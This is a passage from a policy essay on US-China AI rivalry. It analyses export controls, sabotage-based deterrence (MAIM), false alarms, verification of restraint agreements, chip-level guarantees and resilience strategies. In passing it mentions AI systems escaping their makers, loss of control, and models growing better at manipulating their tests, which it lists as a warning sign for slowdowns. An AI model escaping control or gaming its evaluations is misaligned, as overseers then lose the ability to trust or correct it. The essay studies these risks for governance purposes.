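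This is an argument about how states would behave rather than evidence of how they have behaved. It matters only if China isn't already racing, and there is some support for the view that it isn't. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

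American officials have often given China as a reason to hurry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an Axios column about private conversations with President Biden's senior officials, which describes every move as "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led Congress to sacrifice regulation at home. At a Senate hearing in 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of winning against China. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". Fear of China may have motivated the senators, but it was also convenient for OpenAI, which wanted light regulation.

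RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports a similar link between fear and haste. In a RAND exercise, participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding. Fear may have made the first group favour a race, or people who already favoured one may have been quicker to express fear.

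Chinese commentators have reacted angrily to American talk of dominance. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He accused Washington of militarising AI and said Beijing would strengthen its own position. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reports that Chinese experts think American anxiety about China is distorting American policy. Both statements were made for the public, the second in a state newspaper, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately fear or plan.

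Even the American debate about slowing AI did not reassure Chinese experts. According to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), they thought that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop both aimed to contain China. They had some grounds for this. Amodei wanted to slow down while keeping export controls, on the view that the United States can do so safely only if China slows too. Beijing can see such controls as an attempt to win, even if Americans intend them to make restraint safe.

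The best evidence of a Chinese reaction concerns chips. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy*, argues that American containment is fuelling China's plans for advanced technology. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November and stood to gain from sales to China, argued that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates how different American policies would affect the gap in computing capacity. The table gives American capacity in 2030 as a multiple of the capacity available to Chinese companies.

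| American policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls and more deals with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If strict controls provoked China into a successful expansion of its chip industry that it would not otherwise have managed, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as without strict controls. China's reaction would cancel the benefit of the controls by 2030 but not reverse it, and the United States would have had a larger lead in the meantime (twelvefold in 2027 instead of sevenfold). After 2030, the United States would face a rival with a strong chip industry of its own.

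So export controls backfire, at least over these few years, only if China reacts very strongly. It is also unclear how much China still reacts to each new American decision. In November the US Commerce Department made it much harder for Chinese developers to rent American computing power in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group thinks American policy will probably remain muddled, but expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance anyway.

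Building chip factories is a slower reaction than a sprint to superintelligence, and a state might build them for ordinary economic reasons.

### Commercial and domestic motives

Some writers doubt that the two governments' fears drive AI development at all. *The three main doctrines* quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. Chinese companies also face competition at home, which Lin (2026) describes as brutal in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, and an American slowdown would not remove that pressure.

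Prestige is another possible motive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work on the role of prestige in the space race and how it might affect rivalry over AI. It also finds that most scholars don't call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons, but they think the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

If China's main motives are commerce and prestige, American preparations have less effect on what it does. Racing is then less provocative, and China is more likely to push ahead whatever the United States does. Both effects strengthen the case for racing in the example.

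But a Chinese company that gives away its model weights to win users is not racing for a decisive strategic advantage. A planner could be almost certain that Chinese companies will keep competing and still think a secret government project to dominate the world is unlikely. The table should use the probability of such a project, which American behaviour also seems more likely to change than the probability that companies keep competing. Beijing would let its companies compete even without an American threat, but it would need a strong reason to take most of the country's chips away from them.

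American progress can also speed up Chinese progress without frightening anyone, by giving Chinese companies better models to distil.

Fear clearly affects how people in both countries talk about AI, and it has probably strengthened China's drive to make its own chips. There is little direct evidence that it has changed the pace of frontier research in China, so the jump from 20% to 90% in the example may be much too large. But a planner who assumes that the rival will race regardless assumes no jump at all, and this evidence doesn't support that either.

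### From racing to preventive attack

If losing the race would be fatal, a state that expects to lose has a reason to stop the leader by force. Suppose domination by a rival would be a loss of 100, and attacking the rival's project would prevent it but bring an expected loss of 40, mostly from the risk of war. If the project has a 30% chance of leading to domination, waiting has an expected loss of 30, so the state should wait. A worst-case planner treats the 30% as a certainty, so it expects to lose 100 by waiting and attacks instead.

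The rival can make the same calculation. If it expects an attack, it has reason to hide its project, finish it sooner or strike first. Any of these would make the first state more suspicious. As Rendall and colleagues point out, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. AI makes this worse because nobody can count it the way they can count planes or missiles, so both sides might go into a war expecting to win.

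People have contemplated preventive attacks on new technologies before. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases the United States let its rival develop nuclear weapons. A government that thought it was about to lose its independence permanently might be more willing to attack.

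RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds across a series of game models that adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the two sides compete harder and the situation less stable. Cooperation can become possible when the models include dangers that both sides share, such as misaligned AI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

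Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. A state that understands this has little reason to begin.

Rivals would have a motive to act whether or not the project stayed under control. A state with sole control of superintelligence could threaten their survival, and so could a superintelligence that escaped. They could respond in steps:

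1. They would spy on the developer's staff and systems.
2. They could secretly sabotage its training runs or make its chips fail more often.
3. They could openly attack its data centres or power plants through computer networks.
4. They could bomb those sites.
5. They could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would probably make bombing unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by putting its data centres underground. Building them there could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

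Hendrycks and colleagues argue against the Manhattan Project for AGI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed. They say that satellites would easily spot the project's compound and that China would not wait for it to succeed. They accept much of the case for assuming the worst, since they think sole control of superintelligence could let its owner dominate other states. They conclude that an open bid for such control would fail because rivals who feared that outcome would act to stop it.

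Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a probability for each:

- China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70%).
- If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

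Multiplying Delaney's three estimates gives about 25%. They are one person's estimates, but they show how many things have to go right. They also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that the first two claims hold and the third does not, in which case sabotage may lead to a war instead of a slowdown.

### Unclear thresholds and false alarms

Under nuclear deterrence, a government has to respond to a nuclear attack, and it would usually know if one had happened. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has no red line as clear. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise says that deterrence needs a credible threat and a red line that both sides understand, and that the current version of MAIM falls short. A leader in the race could also use what Delaney calls salami-slicing tactics, adding chips and enlarging its training runs gradually so that no single step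 seems worth a war.

Arms inspectors have often relied on physical measurements to decide difficult cases. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, although a treaty banned only one. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No equivalent test can show in advance whether an AI system will be dangerous. Governments would also have to observe the system first, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) acknowledge.

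Even a fairly good intelligence service would therefore raise many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that the rival has started a project dangerous enough to justify sabotage. The intelligence service notices such a project 90% of the time, and raises a false alarm in 10% of the years when there isn't one. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. If two states watch each other for five years and neither ever starts a dangerous project, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 65%, assuming the errors are independent.

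Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how deterrence could lead to nuclear war. A state might wrongly believe that its rival is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. If better security has made cyberattacks useless, the state could only stop the training with missiles, and firing them risks nuclear war. They don't reject deterrence, because a race would also make nuclear war more likely and they can't tell which danger is greater.

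Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr thinks it gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because mutually assured destruction kept the peace by making a first strike pointless, while MAIM depends on a readiness to strike first. MAIM could also reward speed, since a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might be able to stop them from acting. He also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons.

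Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the race creates most of these dangers, and that states would spy on and sabotage each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They suggest one fairly specific red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have said that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

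Starting with minor sabotage would limit the harm from a false alarm, since a ruined training run is much less serious than a bombed data centre. But the victim can't see the motive, because a state that only wants to stop a dangerous project and a state that wants to win the race would both sabotage the leader. A victim that assumes the worst will prepare for a rival that wants to win. Delaney thinks the United States would probably respond to sabotage by escalating if China was racing ahead at the same time, and that an offer of mutual restraint would make the United States more willing to negotiate.

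Much also depends on how long governments have to check their suspicions. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have this taking months or years. If it took months, officials could investigate an alarm and ask the other side for an explanation.

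## Ways to limit the worst case without racing

Opponents of a restraint agreement describe what would happen if China signed it and cheated. They should compare this with the worst case without an agreement, in which China could also sprint in secret and nobody would have a right to inspect its data centres.

Suppose that with no agreement, American companies make a month of progress every month while a secret Chinese project makes a month and a half, so China gains half a month every month. Now suppose an agreement stops American companies from training stronger models, while a Chinese project slowed by having to hide from inspectors makes half a month of progress every month. China gains at the same rate, so its total gain depends on how long the project stays secret. If inspectors would find it after a year and spies working alone would need two, China gains six months under the agreement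 and twelve without it.

A planner could reverse this result by assuming that inspectors would do no better than spies, or that American officials would stop looking once they had a treaty. Experience with Russia gives some reason to doubt these assumptions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. One speaker at a U.S. congressional hearing thought that the United States could expose, counter and reverse Russian violations more easily inside the treaty than outside it, and that verification had given Americans insight into Russian forces.

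### The breakout test

A cautious planner can accept an agreement if the largest advantage a cheater could gain before others find out and respond is smaller than a decisive lead. As a rule of thumb:

hidden progress per month × (months to detect + months to respond) < decisive lead

Suppose a cheater can advance in secret at half the normal pace, inspectors need eight months to find the project, and the other side needs four more to respond. The cheater gains 0.5 × 12 = 6 months, measured in progress at today's pace. If a decisive lead is twelve months on the same measure, the agreement would keep a cheater that started level from gaining one. A cheater that started six months behind would only draw level.

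The test is much harder to pass if AI speeds up AI research. The table shows how many months of progress a cheater gains at three different paces. In the middle column, the cheater starts at half the normal pace and doubles its speed every three months. In the last column, AI makes the cheater's research four times as fast throughout, so it proceeds at twice the normal pace despite the need to hide.

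| Months to detect and respond | Steady half pace | Half pace, doubling every 3 months | Steady double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 18 |
| 12 | 6 | 22.5 | 24 |

If a twelve-month lead is decisive, the other side has two years to detect cheating and respond in the first case, a little over nine months in the second and less than six in the third. In the second case, the cheater makes more than half of its gains in the last three months of the year, so slightly better inspections could allow the other side to respond in time.

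The rule also assumes that a response stops the gap from growing. If AI is already speeding up the cheater's research, the other side can restart its own programme at the ordinary pace and still fall further behind. To prevent that, it would have to cut off the cheater's chips, disable the cheater's project, or quickly reach the same stage.

The rule assumes steady work, but a stolen model or an exceptional new algorithm could also put the cheater far ahead at once. Delaney thinks such a jump might catch a rival unawares, but would be surprised to see one given how steady progress has been. If AI takes months or years to become superintelligent, a rival probably has time to notice and respond.

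### Effective verification

American officials had a similar test for arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, explained it in 1988, when the Senate was considering the INF Treaty. Verification was "effective" if the United States would discover any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This standard allowed some undetected cheating, as long as it was too small to matter militarily.

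The INF Treaty was the first with extensive verification, including on-site inspections, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. But people disagreed about how to judge violations. Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that many Americans dismissed Soviet violations because they thought secret advantages were insignificant. It considered some violations militarily significant, including a new intercontinental missile and a set of missile-tracking radars. It also objected to treating the ability to monitor as much the same as the ability to verify. A satellite can photograph a radar, but officials still have to agree on what the radar is for and whether it breaks the treaty.

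A state that is sure it can retaliate can tolerate missing dozens of hidden missiles. If a small lead in AI is decisive, almost any violation is militarily significant and inspectors have very little time to find it. In the first example, where the cheater works at half pace and the response takes four months, inspectors have 20 months to find the project if a decisive lead is twelve months, but only two if it is three months. If a decisive lead is two months or less, the agreement fails even if inspectors discover the cheating on the first day.

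Governments can also be slow to respond after they detect a violation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Obama administration began raising concerns about a Russian missile in 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied breaking the treaty. The United States called a meeting of the treaty's verification commission in October 2016 and published the missile's Russian name in late 2017. It also said Russia had deployed several battalions armed with the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

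The INF Treaty case is a warning that governments may respond slowly, though it isn't a fair test of inspections, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States could tolerate the delay because a few battalions of missiles didn't enable Russia to disarm it. If a government took six years to respond to a secret AI project working at half pace, the project would make as much progress as it would in three years at full pace.

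### Guarantees built into chips

One way to find cheating sooner is to make AI chips report how people use them. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor would produce evidence that other countries could use to check that the chip had kept to agreed rules. For example, a company could prove, without revealing its model, that it hadn't exceeded a limit on training.

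Countries would first have to trust the device. Some people suspect the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, so Chinese officials would have reason to worry about hidden flaws in an American design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two countries design the device together or put two processors in each one, one from each country. The device would lock if the processors' outputs didn't match.

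Inspectors would then have to check that factories were building it properly. If they took apart one in every thousand finished devices, and 1,000 doctored devices had been slipped into production, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of those. With 5,000 doctored devices, the chance would be over 99%. This check works well against a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but it is nearly useless against theft, because a spy might need to compromise only one device to extract a finished model.

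Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips only provide evidence, and governments respond if somebody breaks the rules. In the other, the chips block forbidden work, and nobody can change the chips' rules unless all the main powers sign the update.

If the chips only provide evidence, a state that discovers cheating can resume its own work at once, which limits the cheater's gain. But both sides would still have all their computing power, so the collapse of the agreement could start a very fast and dangerous race. Chips that enforce the rules prevent a sudden exit. However, if one state secretly found a way around them, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the cheater could refuse to sign the update needed to lift those restrictions.

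Aarne and Petrie think chips that only provide evidence would usually make for a more stable agreement, unless a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules very briefly. If violations were detected almost immediately, the state would have to gain that advantage within perhaps a few hours, which they didn't find very plausible in April 2025. Amodei's worry in 2026 about AI agents taking over the internet suggests how something that fast might begin, but hijacking computers would fall far short of disarming a nuclear state.

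They also work out when a state would gain by cheating on a rival that complies. They give a state 1 point if both sides comply, W points for winning a race, and nothing for losing or for a catastrophe that harms both. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and v is the chance that the first to cheat wins if it doesn't, complying is better when

W × (1 − d) × v < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 points and that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A state then does better to comply unless cheating first would give it more than a 74% chance of winning. This threshold depends heavily on how much winning is worth. It falls to 56% if winning is worth 2 points, but returns to about 75% if the chance of catastrophe is also raised to 33%.

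An agreement can pass this test and still require a lot of trust, because the formula assumes that the rival complies. With Aarne and Petrie's first set of values, and even odds in a race that both sides start together, the trust threshold is 21% if the first to cheat would win 55% of the time, 42% if they would win 60%, and 83% if they would win 70%. Faster detection brings a cheater's odds closer to even, so each side can comply with less confidence in the other.

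Hardware guarantees address the danger that a rival will secretly use known chips for forbidden training. They don't address hidden stocks of older chips, chips that a government claims to have lost, or better algorithms that need little computing power. Hardware guarantees shouldn't alarm a rival if both sides adopt them, but a device that one side designed and could use to switch off the other's chips would.

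### Brakes and bargains

Wagman proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, rather than on a pace of development. If these signs showed that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models becoming better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of computing power.

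Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying makes strategic sense. In May, Wagman (2026) had called for governments to bring in people experienced in getting binding commitments from parties that don't trust each other. Wagman has that experience, as a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force. The task force publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which can make banks wary of dealing with them. The United States and China would be much harder to punish this way.

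The plan covers both a rival that keeps going when both sides should be slowing down and loss of control by either side. It should alarm a rival less than a permanent cap would, since it restricts nobody until the warning signs appear. But by then, AI may be doing much of the research, so a cheater could make hidden progress unusually fast and inspectors would have the least time to find it. The two governments would need working inspections well before a slowdown began. They would also have to agree that a warning sign had appeared, even though the side in the lead would have a strong motive to deny it.

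China may not want any such agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia, says China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. Salib and Simon Goldstein expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that to get a mutual deal on pacing, the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China.

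The obvious way for the United States to press China to accept a deal is to threaten tighter limits on trade in chips and rented computing power. Those limits would leave China worse off without a deal, so even a leadership that distrusted the United States might prefer to sign. Unlike reassurance alone, the threat would also work on a China that wanted to win and did not fear the United States.

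The United States would have to offer something in return, and relaxing the limits could make cheating easier. If China struggles to expand its chip production, Rhodium Group's estimates imply that looser controls would more than triple its computing capacity relative to the United States in 2030. If this raised the pace of a hidden project in proportion, from 0.5 to 1.7 months of progress per month, a cheater would make about 20 months of progress in a year instead of six. The increase would probably be smaller, because research also depends on people and ideas, but an agreement that passed the breakout test could then fail it. The United States could reduce this problem by selling only chips with hardware guarantees.

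Threatening to restrict Chinese AI unless Beijing accepts a safety agreement would also alarm China. A column in Jewish World Review notes that Chinese researchers were publishing about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. It concludes that China already takes the risks seriously, and that the difficulty is persuading its officials that AI safety isn't "another name for holding China back". The threat would make them harder to persuade. The column expresses hope for mutual visibility rather than trust, because without visibility leaders on both sides will "assume the worst".

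The fear of permanent second place also affects what an agreement has to limit. Aarne and Petrie expect the leading state to offer a narrow promise, such as not building weapons that would defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. The state that is behind should be wary, because it may be too weak to object by the time someone invents an unforeseen weapon of this kind. It should instead demand limits on the lead itself while it still has influence. These could include caps on computing power, shared access to the best models, or a veto that lets each side disable much of the other's AI hardware. Such a veto would be a milder version of mutual assured AI malfunction, since each side could switch off the other's hardware without sabotaging it.

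*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) makes the more ambitious proposal that both countries back the world's best AI lab together. Neither country would then have to fear the other winning alone, unless the other was also running a secret lab. Each would therefore still need inspections outside the joint project, and the shared lab could still lose control of its AI.

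### Preparing without an agreement

A government can also take steps to protect itself even if China refuses to sign any agreement. None of these steps requires it to train a stronger model sooner.

| Preparation | Danger it limits | Danger it leaves | Would it alarm the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better intelligence | A rival that is secretly ahead or cheating | A sudden advance in algorithms, or a change of intentions | Hardly if it uses satellites, more if it uses hacking |
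| Protecting model weights | A sudden jump through theft | Progress that the rival makes by itself | Not much |
| Ability to resume development | A cheater's lead that keeps growing | A decisive lead gained before anyone notices | Yes, if it allows a very fast restart |
| Resilience | Attack or coercion by a rival that is ahead | New weapons that arrive too fast to counter | Depends on the defences |

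Mazarr expects intelligence about other countries' AI to become more important than reports on their armed forces. It would have to cover which abilities are advancing fastest, who was behind an attack, and whether an AI system had escaped its makers. Satellites are the safest source because they can't interfere with what they observe. A hacker who breaks into a laboratory's network to watch a training run could also ruin the run, so the laboratory's government may think the spying is preparation for sabotage. More intelligence can therefore make a crisis worse if the other side discovers how its rival collected it.

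Protecting model weights is the easiest of these measures to defend, because it also keeps dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, an aim the United States and China share. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep models out of the hands of "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). A government could share its protection methods with its rival. It should avoid hiding what kinds of models it is building, since secrecy would give a suspicious rival less evidence of restraint.

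A state that signs an agreement can keep its chips, researchers and tested plans ready so that it can resume quickly if the other side cheats. After the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the United States similarly maintained the facilities it would need to start testing again. If such a reserve shortens the response from four months to one, the total delay falls from twelve months to nine. In the middle column of the earlier table, this cuts a cheater's gain from 22.5 months of progress to 10.5, which is low enough to pass the test if a decisive lead is twelve months.

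But the rival could keep a reserve too. If that doubled its starting pace when it cheated, it would gain 21 months of progress in the same nine months, and the agreement would fail again. Aarne and Petrie use the term "compute overhang" for computing power that a state can immediately turn to forbidden work. A reserve is safer if using it takes several weeks and some visible preparation. A state could still respond to cheating, but would find it harder to launch a surprise sprint.

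### Riding out a rival's lead

A government can also try to ensure it would survive being behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base an American strategy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which RAND published in April. They think an all-out race poses serious security risks for the United States and is driven by the belief that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing military AI, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. The aim is to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI development takes, and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders.

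Mazarr's similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. It also describes resilience in more detail. The United States would disperse and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, greatly improve its cyber defences, and prepare essential services to keep working after an attack. It would also preserve its ability to retaliate by several means, as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War.

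These preparations make sense even if China has no wish to attack, because they also help against terrorists and AI systems that nobody controls. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds a commercial reason. In some of its scenarios, AI accidents are a normal part of life, and even modest advantages in resilience could grow over time into decisive competitive ones. Advocates of racing who care about American power should therefore want resilience too.

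The weakness of resilience is that defences have to keep up with attacks. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons probably only give a state time to invest in better protection for its deterrent, and that a state without comparable AI would be too slow and would eventually lose its power. Mazarr partly agrees, since Resilient Equilibrium includes enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, but expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, which would give defenders time. Resilience is much less reassuring if a rival can go from a small lead to new weapons within weeks.

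A state that only needs time to defend itself can stay close behind the leader without racing for first place. But a rival may see the same investment in chips and data centres whether the state is trying to lead or only to keep up. The state's choice of defences can help show which it is doing. Backup power stations and better-protected hospitals threaten nobody. Harder-to-find submarines help a state retaliate without helping it disarm its rival. A national missile defence is more provocative, because a state that could block retaliation would have less to fear from striking first.

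Resilience could also make an agreement easier to verify. If better defences raised the decisive lead from three months to twelve, inspectors would have 20 months instead of two to find the half-pace project in the first example. Nobody knows how many months such defences would add, but the United States could start building them without China's consent.
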